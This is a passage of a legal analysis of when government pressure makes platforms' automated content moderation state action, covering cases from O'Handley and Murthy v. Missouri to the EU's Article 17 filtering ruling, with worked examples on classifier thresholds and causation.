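The 98% figure is weak evidence about whether Twitter used its own judgment, because an office that reports only obvious violations will have a very high success rate, and so will an office whose requests nobody checks. A better test would be whether Twitter treated similar posts the same way when ordinary users reported them. O'Handley's case offers slight evidence that Twitter did use its judgment. He alleged that the office wanted his tweet taken down, but Twitter left it up with a label.

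O'Handley's claim against the secretary of state got further. The court held that reporting the tweet was an act of the state and that he had standing to challenge it. He lost because the office made a request without any threat and had no power to punish Twitter for refusing. So a user in this position loses against the company because it is private, and against the official because the request is lawful.

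### *Children's Health Defense v. Meta*

Children's Health Defense, which Robert F. Kennedy Jr. founded to campaign on vaccine safety, came closer to an argument about automated systems. Starting in 2019, Meta put warnings on the group's Facebook page, disabled its donation button and stopped it from buying ads. Meta's algorithms picked out posts that might contain misinformation, and outside fact-checkers classified them. The group argued that because Meta deferred to the CDC for authoritative information, its algorithms applied a standard the government had supplied.

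The Ninth Circuit rejected this by two votes to one. Judge Eric Miller wrote that joint action requires an agreement about a particular action, and a shared wish to contain "misinformation" could mean removing posts, demoting them or answering them. He contrasted an earlier stage of the PG&E litigation, in which the worker had alleged that federal regulators pressed the utility to exclude anyone who used or sold drugs, a standard specific enough to dictate a result. The term "misinformation" is too vague to do that. Meta was also entitled to promote its own belief in vaccination, even though the government shared it.

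The point about vagueness is weaker for software than for people, because a classifier can't work from the bare word "misinformation". If engineers train it on the CDC's list of false claims, the standard becomes quite precise. The company might also stop making its own decisions. In November 2025, while Kennedy was health secretary, the CDC changed its website to cast doubt on its earlier statement that vaccines do not cause autism. A filter that automatically followed the website would have changed what it removed, even though nobody at the company had changed their mind. But Miller also reasoned that the government had not required Meta to defer to the CDC, and that reason still holds in this case.

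Collins, dissenting, would have let the group seek an injunction against Meta. He relied on *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), which concerned federal rules that allowed, but did not require, railroads to test certain workers for drugs and alcohol. The Supreme Court still treated the tests as government searches. The rules overrode state laws and union contracts that might have prevented testing, gave the government a right to the results, and required railroads to take workers off the job if they refused a test. Section 230, a federal law, shields platforms from most lawsuits over users' posts and over their own removal of posts. Collins thought it had likewise given Meta a special power over other people's speech. He concluded that the First Amendment applied when Meta worked with officials on how to use that power.

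He could point to a good deal of cooperation between Meta and the White House. According to the documents he considered, White House officials complained that Meta was not stopping a "disinfo dozen" that included Kennedy. Meta discussed with them how to limit true posts that discouraged vaccination. On February 9, 2021, it told the White House it would begin enforcing a policy immediately, and it took down Kennedy's Instagram account the next day.

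Section 230 is the weak part of this argument. Miller answered that it protects a platform equally whether it removes a post or leaves it up, whereas the railroad rules plainly favored testing. Collins's account of the cooperation is harder to dismiss. The majority declined to rely on many of the documents he cited because the group had submitted them only on appeal, though it added that they showed Meta and the government often disagreed. The case is therefore a poor guide to how a court would rule after a full trial on whether officials had helped write a platform's rules.

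### *Hines v. Stamos*

Researchers also send flags. In 2020 researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory, the University of Washington, the analysis firm Graphika and the Atlantic Council, a think tank, formed the Election Integrity Partnership to track rumors about voting. Outsiders, including election officials, could send it tips. Its analysts opened a file, or "ticket", for each rumor and sometimes forwarded the ticket to a platform. A smaller successor, the Virality Project, tracked rumors about COVID-19 vaccines.

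Jill Hines, a health activist in Louisiana, and Jim Hoft, who founded the website The Gateway Pundit, sued the researchers in 2023, alleging that the researchers had conspired with the federal government to censor them. The case went to Judge Terry Doughty. That summer, in the litigation that became *Murthy*, he barred much of the federal government from contacting platforms about content. On July 1, 2026, he dismissed the suit against the researchers because Hines and Hoft lacked standing. They had not shown traceability, a link between their injuries and what the researchers did.

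The evidence was thin. DiResta (2026), one of the defendants, writes in *Happy July 4! We beat Stephen Miller in court* that only one ticket mentioned Hines's content, and that an analyst had marked it as outside the project's scope. Nineteen tickets involved The Gateway Pundit, and some recommended removal. But passages of the ruling in Masnick (2026), *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed*, show that the platforms' replies varied. Sometimes a platform said that the post broke no rule, and sometimes it had already added a label. DiResta says that platforms took no action on about two-thirds of the content the partnership sent them. The remaining third is far below California's 98%, which suggests that at least some platforms were checking the flagged posts.

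The University of Washington is a public university, and private researchers who conspire with officials can become state actors. Masnick therefore oversimplifies a little when he says Doughty should have dismissed the case at once because private academics cannot violate the First Amendment. Doughty did not need to decide whether any of the defendants had become state actors. He also changed his order so that the plaintiffs may refile the suit.

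### Automated scanning for child abuse images

Courts have looked most closely at automated matching in criminal cases about images of child sexual abuse. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government but not by private parties, so defendants whose accounts a company scanned often argue that the company was searching as the government's agent.

Federal law gives the argument some support. Companies do not have to look for these images, but they must report any they find to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a nonprofit clearinghouse that passes reports to the police. Courts have generally held that the scanning is still private. The Ninth Circuit did so for searches by Yahoo and Facebook in *United States v. Carsten Rosenow* (2022). Andreas Rauch Sharak argued that federal statutes had made Google a government agent, according to the Wisconsin Law Journal's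 *Fourth Amendment-Private Search Doctrine* (2026). Wisconsin's supreme court ruled against him in February 2026, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW holds that ESP was not acting as government agent* (2026).

But in the Tenth Circuit's *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals court judge, held that the Fourth Amendment applied to the clearinghouse even though it was nominally private. AOL's filter had stopped an email after matching one of its four attached images, and the clearinghouse had then opened the email and all four attachments. Congress had assigned the clearinghouse 22 programs to help law enforcement, and about 75% of its money came from the federal government, according to Techdirt's *Court Says Child Porn Clearinghouse Acts As A Government Entity*.

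A later dispute is about what the police may do after a match. According to the Eleventh Circuit's *United States of America v. Richard Edward Brillhart* (2026), a Google employee looks at an image, confirms that it shows child abuse, and adds its hash value and a category to a database. When the same hash value turns up in another account, Google reports the file without opening it. In Brillhart's case, a police officer then opened the file without a warrant.

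The Eleventh Circuit held in July 2026 that the officer could lawfully view the file without a warrant, because the officer was virtually certain to see only what Google had already found. Two other federal appeals courts agree and three disagree, including the Fourth Circuit, which held in March 2026 that police needed a warrant but let prosecutors use the evidence. The Eleventh Circuit did not decide whether a private search needs any human involvement, because a Google employee had once looked at an identical file.

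The U.S. Supreme Court could take up the subject. In another Wisconsin case, Snapchat's software matched a video from Michael Gasper's account, and a state analyst was the first person to open it (Justia, *Wisconsin Supreme Court Opinion Summaries*). Gasper lost in January 2026 and petitioned the U.S. Supreme Court in April. A privacy group, the Project for Privacy & Surveillance Accountability (2026), told the Court in a brief that the government's mandate coerces companies into reporting.

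### What carries over to speech

*Skinner* is the most directly relevant case because it shows the government can be responsible for a private act that it permitted and encouraged but did not compel. A law that authorized platforms to delete whatever an agency listed, overrode their contracts with users and gave the agency a report of each deletion would closely resemble the railroad rules. *Ackerman* suggests that the government could not avoid responsibility for such a list by having a nonprofit keep it, if Congress had set the nonprofit's duties and paid most of its costs.

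*Brillhart* may be useful to users too, although the defendant lost. The court reasoned that the computer merely saved one person the trouble of confirming what another had already concluded. On that view, what matters about an automatic match is who made the original judgment. At Google it was an employee. If a police unit puts a political video on a list and a platform deletes every copy, the software is repeating the judgment of the police. (The court was deciding how much the officer learned by opening the file, not who was responsible for the match, so this is only an analogy.)

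The parallel fails when the meaning of a post depends on context. An image of child abuse is illegal in almost anyone's account, so a matching fingerprint is nearly enough to show that a post is illegal. But a massacre video has the same fingerprint whether an account shares it as propaganda or as evidence of a war crime. Park (2025) raises a similar concern about the Cooper Davis Act, a bill that would make companies report drug crimes to the government. Whether a message is about a drug deal depends heavily on context, yet the bill would encourage companies to search for such messages automatically and on a large scale.

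The scanning cases apply even less well to classifiers. The court in *Brillhart* relied on the near-perfect accuracy of hash matching, but a classifier that scores a new post at 0.8 is making a prediction about content that no person may have seen.

The scanning cases also end with a government act that the defendant can challenge, because an officer opens the file and a prosecutor uses it. When a platform deletes a flagged post, no official has to do anything more. The user has to show that the deletion itself was a government act, which O'Handley failed to do.

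### When the company's own rules prove little

Hannah Bloch-Wehba, a law professor, argues in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that courts end their inquiry too soon when they find that a platform followed its own policy. Police units that search the internet for illicit material report it through the companies' tools, and some companies treat them as "trusted flaggers" whose reports get faster attention. In her view, such permanent cooperation makes it hard to tell a private decision from a public one.

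She is right that a company's formal ownership of a rule can hide how much a government report affects the outcome. Suppose a platform removes any post that scores above 0.9, and its software adds 0.15 to the score of any post that a health agency reports. A vaccine post that scores 0.8 stays up if an ordinary user reports it and comes down if the agency does. The company wrote both rules, so under *O'Handley* the removal is probably private action. But Watford was describing a portal that moved reports to the front of a line, where an employee would read each post. In this example, the agency's report determines whether the post comes down, and no employee reads it.

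Courts still have good reasons not to treat every report as state action. Election offices need to be able to warn a platform about a fake account that gives the wrong voting date. DiResta says platforms took down little content after her project's reports, and almost all of it was threats of violence, phishing and fake official accounts. Bloch-Wehba herself accepts that companies might stop cooperating if cooperation brought constitutional duties.

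A broad rule would also interfere with the companies' own speech rights. If a report from an official were enough to make a platform a state actor, the platform could no longer remove the reported post for its viewpoint, and officials could protect posts by reporting them.

These objections are much weaker when a company has agreed in advance to delete whatever an agency lists. *O'Handley* treats a flag as persuasion, but persuasion requires someone who can consider the request and refuse it, and software that deletes every match does neither. The arrangement might even satisfy the joint action test as Miller described it, because the company and the agency would have agreed on exactly what would happen to each listed file. The company could truthfully reply that it chose to join and can leave, but the oil company in *Lugar* also chose to go to the clerk. A court could hold this company responsible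 without treating every tip from an election office as state action.

A user would first have to learn that the arrangement existed. EFF's *A (Very) Narrow Path to Holding Social Media Companies Legally Liable* recommends that companies voluntarily tell users when a government has asked for action on their posts, and publicly disclose any role officials played in drafting or enforcing the companies' rules. If a post is removed because it matches a file on a shared list, the notice would also need to identify who added the file, since the platform that deletes a copy may never have dealt with the official who listed it.

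## Proving that the government caused an automated decision, and getting a remedy

A user who learns that officials contacted a platform still has to show that the contact led to a particular removal. In the Supreme Court case *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the plaintiffs could not show this despite more than 26,000 pages of evidence.

### What officials told the platforms

Missouri and Louisiana sued dozens of federal officials and agencies in May 2022. Jill Hines and Jim Hoft joined the suit that August, along with Jay Bhattacharya, Martin Kulldorff and Aaron Kheriaty, three doctors who had questioned lockdowns and mandates. The plaintiffs alleged that officials had pressured platforms into removing or demoting their posts about COVID-19 and elections.

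The harshest messages came from the White House, which spent much of 2021 questioning Facebook about vaccine posts. One official wrote that colleagues were "considering our options on what to do about it". Rob Flaherty, the director of digital strategy, complained about a post Facebook had left up and added, "last time we did this dance, it ended in an insurrection". In public, White House spokespeople asked platforms to do more and raised possible changes to antitrust law and Section 230.

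Other agencies were milder. Surgeon General Vivek Murthy published an advisory urging platforms to redesign their recommendation algorithms. The CDC sent platforms examples of false claims, and platforms often asked it to check other claims. The FBI warned before the 2020 election that Russia might leak hacked documents, and some companies then banned hacked material. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) forwarded other people's reports of false election posts to platforms, usually with a note saying it would not reward or punish a company for its response.

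Judge Doughty's injunction of July 2023 covered most of these bodies. The Fifth Circuit narrowed it but agreed that officials had probably coerced or significantly encouraged the platforms. In June 2024 the Supreme Court reversed 6–3. Justice Barrett's majority opinion held that no plaintiff had standing to seek an injunction, so it did not decide whether anyone had coerced Facebook.

### Why the causal link broke

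To have standing, a plaintiff must have an injury that is traceable to the defendant and that a court order would probably redress. Barrett wrote that for each defendant official or agency, at least one plaintiff had to show that the defendant pressed a particular platform about a particular topic before the platform restricted that plaintiff's posts on the topic. EFF notes that this test could have been a little harder, because plaintiffs do not have to show that the official singled out their own posts.

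The main obstacle to proving causation was that the platforms had their own reasons for removing posts. Facebook had been removing false health claims since 2018, and Barrett said it expanded its COVID-19 rules in early February 2021, before the White House began contacting it. Platforms also consulted outside experts, and they sometimes told the White House that a post it disliked broke no rule. The Fifth Circuit had reasoned that because the government pressed for years and the platforms suppressed the same views, the pressure probably contributed to every decision. Barrett rejected this reasoning as far too general. She also said that many of Doughty's factual findings appeared to be clearly erroneous. For example, he had written that Twitter set up a streamlined process for "censorship requests", but the document he cited was about an account impersonating President Biden's granddaughter.

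When the Court examined individual restrictions, it rejected most of the claimed links to the government. LinkedIn had restricted Kulldorff, but nothing in the record showed that the White House had ever communicated with LinkedIn. Twitter had applied its rule against sharing intimate images without consent to a post with photos of Hunter Biden, though Hoft blamed the FBI's warning about hacked documents. The post also belonged to Hoft's brother, not to Hoft.

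Hines had the best case. In May 2022 Facebook restricted her account for sharing an article about heart inflammation in vaccinated teenagers. About a year earlier the CDC had warned Facebook about unsubstantiated claims of side effects, but there was no evidence that it had mentioned heart inflammation. Barrett acknowledged that Hines had "one or two potentially viable links". But Facebook had begun reducing the reach of her pages in October 2020, before nearly all of its contact with the White House and the CDC, so it might have acted against her later posts anyway.

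That inference is reasonable but limited. Facebook's earlier treatment of Hines shows that it would have taken some action against her posts without the government, but not that it would have done as much. A platform can demote a user's posts on its own initiative and then delete them because an official insists.

### Why past harm was not enough

The plaintiffs wanted an order against future pressure, so past restrictions mattered only as evidence of what was likely to happen next. By August 2022, when Hines joined the case, White House messages about COVID-19 had nearly stopped. The CDC had ended its meetings with platforms in March, and CISA had stopped forwarding reports by the middle of the year.

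The plaintiffs replied that the platforms were still enforcing rules they had adopted under pressure. Barrett accepted that this might be true but said an injunction would not help, because it would stop officials' threats but leave the platforms free to keep the rules. Facebook was still restricting Hines's posts in spring 2023, when the White House was about to disband its COVID-19 team. A plaintiff who proves that an official caused a rule can therefore still lose if the official has stopped pressing the company and the company might keep the rule.

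The Court also rejected the argument that the plaintiffs could sue because they had been deprived of other people's posts. A listener can sue only if they have a specific connection to the speaker, as when professors invite a foreign scholar to a conference and the government refuses the scholar a visa.

### Justice Alito's dissent

Justice Alito, joined by Justices Thomas and Gorsuch, focused on Hines, Facebook, the White House and the Surgeon General's office. He thought the officials had plainly coerced Facebook. The company depended on Section 230, feared an antitrust suit, and needed the government to negotiate with the European Union so that it could keep moving data across the Atlantic. After President Biden said in July 2021 that platforms were "killing people", Facebook asked what the White House expected, and within weeks it tightened its policies again. Under one change, Facebook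 counted an account's removed posts toward its "demotion threshold", the point at which Facebook would show the account's posts to fewer people.

On causation, Alito relied on *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). New York had challenged a plan to add a citizenship question to the census, arguing that some noncitizens would not respond and the state could lose federal money and a seat in Congress. The Court allowed the suit even though nobody could say which households the question would deter. Alito argued that Hines's case was at least as strong because Facebook's policies govern all its moderation, so officials who got the policies changed must have affected some of its decisions about her. Barrett answered that the census evidence clearly showed the question reducing responses, while the evidence about Facebook was murky. She added that Hines had never claimed several of the links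 Alito drew for her.

The census case is a weak precedent for another reason. New York's injury depended on a total, so it did not matter which households didn't respond, whereas a speaker's injury depends on what happened to that speaker's posts. Alito's argument works better for Hines, whom Facebook restricted many times, than it would for someone who lost a single post.

His best evidence was in a footnote. In February 2021 Facebook began removing posts that said the virus had leaked from a laboratory, which until then it had only demoted. According to documents that a House committee later published, a Facebook executive explained that the company was "under pressure from the administration and others to do more". This change seems to have been part of the February expansion that Barrett cited as proof of Facebook's independence. The executive's remark is about as direct as evidence of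 influence over a rule gets, although "and others" leaves some doubt. But it doesn't show that Facebook removed any particular post because the rule had changed.

### A worked example: one post and a lower threshold

A plaintiff in this position has to prove both that the official caused the company to change its system and that the change caused the removal. In a hypothetical case, a company lowers its classifier's removal threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 shortly after a call from an official. On the same week's posts, the classifier removes 1,000 at the 0.90 threshold and 1,600 at 0.80.

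The lower threshold caused 600 of the 1,600 removals, since the other 1,000 posts would have come down anyway. If a speaker knows only that the platform removed their post, the chance that the lower threshold caused the removal is 600 in 1,600, or 37.5%. If the evidence about the call makes it 60% likely that the official caused the lower threshold, the chance that the official caused the removal is 60% of 37.5%, or 22.5%.

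Now suppose the speaker obtains the platform's log. If the post scored 0.85, it came down only because of the lower threshold, so the chance that the official caused the removal rises to 60%. If it scored 0.95, it would have come down under either threshold, and the chance falls to zero.

These figures rest on several assumptions. The two cases involve the same classifier and posts and differ only in the threshold. Software removes every post above the threshold, and nothing else, such as a complaint from another user, would have removed this one. The speaker is equally likely to have written any of the 1,600 posts. The post's score has no bearing on whether the official caused the change. If the official did not cause the change, the company would have lowered the threshold anyway.

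In a civil trial a plaintiff usually has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. A speaker with a logged score of 0.85 could meet that standard, and a speaker without a log could not, even if everyone agreed that the official had caused the change, because 37.5% is still less than half. With the official's role at 60%, removals would have to rise from 1,000 to more than 6,000 before a speaker without a log passed 50%. (Judges don't literally calculate like this, and many are wary of relying on statistics alone.)

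The same numbers help explain why Barrett and Alito disagreed. Suppose the speaker lost five posts and has no log. If the official caused the change, there is about a 90% chance that at least one of the five was among the 600. Including the possibility that the official didn't cause the change, the chance is 54%. That is roughly Alito's argument about Hines. But the 54% figure is right only if the five scores are unrelated, and one person's posts about one subject probably score alike, which brings the figure back toward 22.5%. Barrett also wanted evidence about a specific restriction, and this calculation doesn't identify which of the five posts the official was responsible for.

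### When AI makes causation easier to prove, and when it makes it harder

Automation can give a plaintiff better evidence than was available in the older jawboning cases. In *R.C. Maxwell*, a Pennsylvania bank took down its billboards after receiving a letter from the borough, and nobody could rerun that decision without the letter to see whether the bank would have done the same. A platform that has kept the classifier and threshold it used before the government pressure can run a removed post through them and learn within seconds whether it would still have been removed.

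A language model working from a written prompt may give a different answer each time, but the platform can still test it. Suppose the platform runs the post 100 times with the old prompt, and the model removes it 30 times. The platform then runs the post 100 times with a prompt changed at an official's request, and the model removes it 80 times. If the new wording can only make removal more likely, it accounts for 50 of those 80 removals, or 62.5%.

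All this depends on records held by the platform, which usually isn't a defendant, so the plaintiff needs a subpoena to get them. A court may dismiss the case before then. EFF has often objected that judges demand proof of standing before plaintiffs can gather evidence, though it accepts that the *Murthy* plaintiffs had ample opportunity to gather it. If the platform has deleted its scores, the speaker in the example is left with the earlier figure of 22.5%.

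Retraining makes causation harder to prove than a missing log does. Suppose the company also retrained its classifier when it lowered the threshold. A logged score of 0.85 then comes from the new model. The old model might have scored the same post 0.93, high enough for removal under the old threshold, so the log alone can't show whether the lower threshold caused the removal. The plaintiff also needs a working copy of the old model, which a company that replaces its models every few weeks may not have kept.

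A similar problem arises when the company makes several changes at once. Suppose it first lowered the threshold to 0.85 to prepare for an election, and then to 0.80 after the official called. A post that scored 0.87 came down because of the first change, which was the company's own decision, and a post that scored 0.82 came down because of the second. A dated record can show which change removed which post. But if the company also introduced a new rule that would have removed the second post anyway, undoing the official's change would not have kept that post up, and the company's independent motives would defeat the claim much as they did in *Murthy*.

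Better logs do not change the 60% in the example. Whether the official caused the company to lower the threshold depends on why people at the company acted, and the evidence for that is emails, notes of calls and testimony. The engineer who makes the change may record only that it should "reduce misinformation". The officials in *Rosado* took credit in public, but if an official is more discreet, a plaintiff might be able to prove exactly which change removed the post without being able to prove why the company made it.

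### The *Missouri v. Biden* consent decree

The Supreme Court's ruling concerned only the preliminary injunction, so the *Murthy* case continued. Doughty let the plaintiffs look for more evidence of standing but paused that search soon after President Trump took office. The two sides signed a consent decree on March 23, 2026, and Doughty accepted it two days later, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Biden-Era Social Media Censorship Lawsuit Ends* (2026). By then Bhattacharya had left the case to run the National Institutes of Health, one of the defendants, and Kulldorff had taken a job in its parent department.

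For ten years, the decree bars the Surgeon General, the CDC and CISA from threatening Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn or YouTube with legal, regulatory or economic punishment unless the platforms suppress protected speech. It covers suppression "through altering their algorithms", so a threat meant to make a platform lower a threshold would count. The agencies also may not "unilaterally direct or veto" a platform's moderation decisions, even without a threat. This second ban might apply to an agency's list of banned files if a platform's software automatically deletes every match. But agencies may still give companies information that the companies are free to use as they wish, and the agency would presumably say it had done only that. Officials may also say publicly that a post is wrong.

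The decree is much narrower than the one in the *Daily Wire* case. It protects only posts by Hines, Kheriaty, Hoft, and the agencies and officials of Missouri and Louisiana acting in their official capacity. The injunction does not bind the White House, which had sent the most threatening messages, or the FBI. An earlier paragraph of the decree declares that the government as a whole may not make such threats, but the court cannot enforce that paragraph.

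Enforcement of the rest of the decree is also weak. The plaintiffs must give an agency at least 15 business days to correct a violation before they return to court. The judge can then only order the agency to withdraw its statement and declare the statement void. The decree provides no remedy if a platform has already deleted a post or retrained a classifier because of the threat. In return for the decree, the plaintiffs gave up all claims arising from the case, including any against current and former officials personally.

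The winners described a much bigger result. Senator Eric Schmitt filed the suit as Missouri's attorney general. His office's *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case* (2026) says in a subheading that the settlement "concludes" that the government censored protected speech. The Missouri Attorney General's Office said the decree ended "the biggest violation of the First Amendment in our nation's history". Attorney General Bondi, quoted by the Justice Department (2026), said the Biden administration had coerced social media companies. The Louisiana Attorney General's Office's *Victory for free speech in Louisiana!* quotes Alito's view that the conduct was "blatantly unconstitutional".

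None of this is a finding in the decree, and Alito was writing in dissent. The decree states that nobody may treat it as evidence or an admission about the facts or the law, except where its text explicitly provides otherwise. Its introduction accuses the previous administration of censorship, but only by quoting an executive order by President Trump.

DiResta criticizes this settlement on the same grounds as the *Daily Wire* one, and adds that the decree leaves the agencies free to do what they had actually been doing. But she overstates the Supreme Court's ruling when she writes that the Court held the plaintiffs could not show these agencies had ever sought to do what the decree forbids. The Court held that the plaintiffs had not linked the restrictions on their own speech to the agencies, and it expressly left open the question of coercion.

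The *Washington Post* editorial board praised the agreement as an example that future plaintiffs could use against the government, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)*. Plaintiffs could quote it, but like the *Daily Wire* decree, it would carry little weight as precedent.

### Who can be sued, and for what

Barrett wrote that if the *Murthy* plaintiffs had wanted compensation, tracing their past injuries would have been "the whole ball game". But compensation is almost impossible to get from federal officials. In *Bivens v. Six Unknown Named Agents* (1971), the Supreme Court let a man seek damages from federal agents for an unlawful search although no statute provided for it. The Court has since refused nearly every request to extend that decision, and in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) it held that people cannot use *Bivens* to sue over retaliation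 for their speech. The federal government itself is generally immune from damages claims for violating the Constitution.

Together with *Murthy*, this leaves a large gap in remedies, even for speakers who can prove that the government caused the decision. Suppose the official in the threshold example works for the White House and has since stopped calling. The speaker can prove that the post scored 0.85 and produce an email in which the company says it lowered the threshold out of fear. An injunction would still come too late, and no law provides damages.

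The speaker would be better off if the official worked for a state. Section 1983, a federal civil rights law from 1871, lets people sue state and local officials personally for damages when those officials violate their constitutional rights. These suits don't require a threat of future harm. Under *Uzuegbunam v. Preczewski* (2021), a suit over a completed violation can continue even if the claim is for only one dollar, so a state official can't end it just by promising to stop.

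The Eleventh Amendment shields states and their agencies from most lawsuits in federal court, and a district judge relied on it to dismiss the NRA's claims against Vullo's department and Governor Andrew Cuomo. A federal court can still order a state official to stop an ongoing violation. Cities and counties do not have this protection. They are liable for damages when their own policy or custom causes the violation, but not merely because an employee broke the law.

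Qualified immunity is the biggest obstacle to damages against a state or local official. An official does not have to pay unless court decisions had clearly established, before the official acted, that the conduct was unlawful. The defense does not apply to injunctions, and cities cannot use it.

### *Vullo* after 2024

Qualified immunity can defeat even a plausible coercion claim, as the NRA's case shows. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously in 2024 that the NRA had made such a claim, but it left the Second Circuit free to reconsider Vullo's immunity. In July 2025, that court ordered the remaining claims dismissed in *Nat'l Rifle Ass'n of Am. v. Vullo* (2025).

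Judge Denny Chin accepted that the law already forbade officials to coerce those who spread another person's speech. Rhode Island had pressed book distributors, and a New York borough president had pressed a company to take down a church's billboard. In both cases, officials were trying to stop the speech itself. Vullo allegedly pressed insurers, and selling insurance is not speech. The NRA could still publish, and its advocacy would suffer only indirectly, if it could no longer get insurance and banking. Chin concluded that before 2024 no decision had clearly established that this kind of pressure was unlawful. The result might have been different if Vullo had pressed the printer of the NRA's magazine, an example Justice Jackson gave.

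The court treated *Backpage.com v. Dart* as the closest precedent against Vullo, because the sheriff in that case had also pressured businesses that did not publish anything. It distinguished the case because people paid for ads on the site through the card companies, so cutting off those payments restricted speech more directly.

The NRA argued that the law had been clear since 1963 because the Supreme Court's decision followed from *Bantam Books*. The argument is strong, especially since Justice Sotomayor had written that the 2024 ruling broke no new ground. Chin replied that a general principle is not enough to make the law clear, and that an official could hardly have been expected to know better when the Second Circuit's own judges had got the question wrong in 2022. His reply is somewhat persuasive, but it means that an appeals court's mistake can protect the official whose case it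 misjudged.

The Cato Institute's *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* objects that the court in effect required an earlier case with nearly identical facts, and that Section 1983's text does not mention immunity. Chin denied that the facts must be identical, though he conceded that his distinction was "arguably a narrow one".

The NRA appealed again, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on February 23, 2026, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court declines to take up NRA free speech case* reported that no justice gave a reason or noted a dissent. The refusal left Chin's ruling in place, but it does not mean that the justices agreed with him. The Court has kept taking up other immunity cases. Cushing's *Qualified immunity* (2026) reported in July that Sotomayor had accused the majority of being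 selective about which immunity rulings it reverses.

Chin's reasoning gives little protection to an official who threatens a social media platform. A platform spreads other people's speech, as the distributors in *Bantam Books* did, so that case applies directly. A company that only sells classifiers to platforms is more like an insurer, because it does not publish anyone's posts. An official who threatened such a company before 2024 could probably have claimed immunity as Vullo did, but the Supreme Court's decision that year put later officials on notice.

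Other uses of AI are new enough to give officials a defense. No court has clearly established that an official violates a speaker's rights by threatening a company into lowering a general threshold when the official has never heard of the speaker. It is even less settled whether a chatbot's answers are speech. The first official to make either kind of threat might therefore escape damages. A court can also grant immunity without deciding whether the conduct was lawful, which would leave the law just as unclear for the next case. Cushing quotes Don Willett, a Fifth Circuit judge, who complained that plaintiffs "must produce precedent even as fewer courts are producing precedent."

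## When a law makes automated filtering necessary

When a statute puts pressure on a platform, nobody has to search for emails to show what the government wanted. But a legislature can get posts filtered without requiring a filter. It can make companies liable for illegal posts they miss, or give them very little time to act, and let them choose the method. If a filter then removes a lawful post, the government can say that the company chose to filter.

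### How liability lowers a threshold

Suppose a platform receives ten million posts a day, and a new law makes it liable for the illegal ones. A reviewer who spends a minute on each post can check about 500 in a working day, so checking all ten million would take about 20,000 reviewers. The company will use a classifier whether or not the law mentions one.

The law also affects where the company sets the threshold. Suppose the company loses $1 in goodwill whenever it removes a lawful post or leaves an illegal one up. If the classifier's scores are accurate probabilities, the cheapest policy is to remove any post that is more than 50% likely to be illegal. Now suppose the law raises the cost of a missed illegal post to $9. Removing a post with a 10% chance of being illegal has an expected cost of 90 cents (a 90% chance of losing $1), and so does leaving it up (a 10% chance of losing $9). The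 company therefore lowers its threshold to 10%. The law thus causes the company to remove posts that score between 10% and 50%, more than half of which will be lawful.

A short deadline makes this worse, because the company has no time to check the uncertain posts by hand.

European courts have held governments responsible for such effects. The European Court of Human Rights found that Hungary had violated freedom of expression by holding a platform strictly liable for users' defamatory posts, which in effect required the platform to monitor them (Keller, 2019, *The CJEU's new filtering case, the Terrorist Content Regulation*). The fullest reasoning on automated filters came later, in a copyright case.

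### *Poland v Parliament and Council*

Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive makes large content-sharing platforms such as YouTube directly liable when users upload copyrighted works without permission. To avoid liability, a platform must make its best efforts to get a license and, by high professional standards, to keep out specific works that copyright owners have identified. It must also quickly remove any work an owner reports and try to prevent anyone from uploading it again. Some newer, smaller platforms have lighter duties.

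The original proposal would have required platforms to install recognition tools, but the final text did not mention them. Poland asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, to annul the article, arguing that platforms could comply only by scanning every upload before publication. The European Parliament and the Council, which had adopted the directive, replied that platforms could choose their own methods. They also argued that no restriction on users could be attributed to the EU, because private companies may decide what to carry.

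Advocate General Henrik Saugmandsgaard Øe, who gave the judges an independent opinion before they ruled, rejected both arguments in July 2021. In the CJEU's *Poland v Parliament and Council AG Opinion* (2022), he reasoned that employees could not check most uploads, and that the legislature had replaced a direct order to filter with a liability rule that had the same effect. He accepted that a platform that filters on its own initiative is regulating itself, without interference by a public authority. But these platforms would filter to comply with the directive, even if their own terms also banned infringing uploads. He wrote that the legislature had given them the task of policing copyright, and that it "cannot delegate such a task and at the same time shift all liability" to them.

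The CJEU's judges agreed about attribution in *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022), though they discussed it more briefly. They first found that, in practice, the duty to keep out identified works required platforms to review uploads in advance. Depending on the number and type of files, platforms could do this only with automatic tools, and neither the EU institutions nor the governments supporting them could name an alternative at the hearing. Filtering in advance restricts expression, and the judges attributed that restriction to the EU legislature because it was the "direct consequence" of the liability rule.

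Poland still lost the case. The Charter allows limits on expression if they have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right and are proportionate. Poland had proposed keeping only the duties to seek licenses and remove reported works. The judges agreed that this would restrict speech less, but thought it would also protect copyright less effectively.

The judges then relied on the safeguards in Article 17. Platforms need only make their best efforts to block infringing works, but they must ensure that lawful uploads stay available. Users must be able to quote, criticize and parody copyrighted works. A platform has to block a work only after the owner has supplied the necessary information about it, and it cannot be liable for failing to block material if it would have to assess independently whether that material is illegal. Users can complain, and a person must review the complaint.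 The judges also repeated an earlier ruling that a filter is incompatible with freedom of expression if it cannot adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful content.

This last requirement is difficult to meet. Fingerprinting software can recognize a song in a video but cannot reliably tell whether the video is a parody. A cautious company may block the video and wait for a complaint, although the directive is supposed to protect parodies from the start. EFF expects the risk of liability to make platforms rely on error-prone filters. The judges left much of this problem to national legislatures and courts, and said they were not approving in advance the measures platforms adopted.

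The ruling assigns responsibility according to what the law left companies able to do, so a legislature can't avoid it by leaving the word "filter" out of the text. Companies' independent motives also matter much less here than they did in *Murthy*. Some platforms had used fingerprinting voluntarily since the late 2000s and would presumably have continued without the directive. That might have defeated a claim about one deleted video, but Poland was challenging the law itself and did not have to show that the directive had caused any particular removal.

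Because the ruling attributed the restriction to the legislature, the EU had to justify the filtering and provide protection against its mistakes. This attribution did not make the restriction unlawful, and the ruling did not turn YouTube into a public authority. If the judges had accepted the institutions' argument, the EU would not have had to answer for the filtering under the Charter.

### Court orders and automated search

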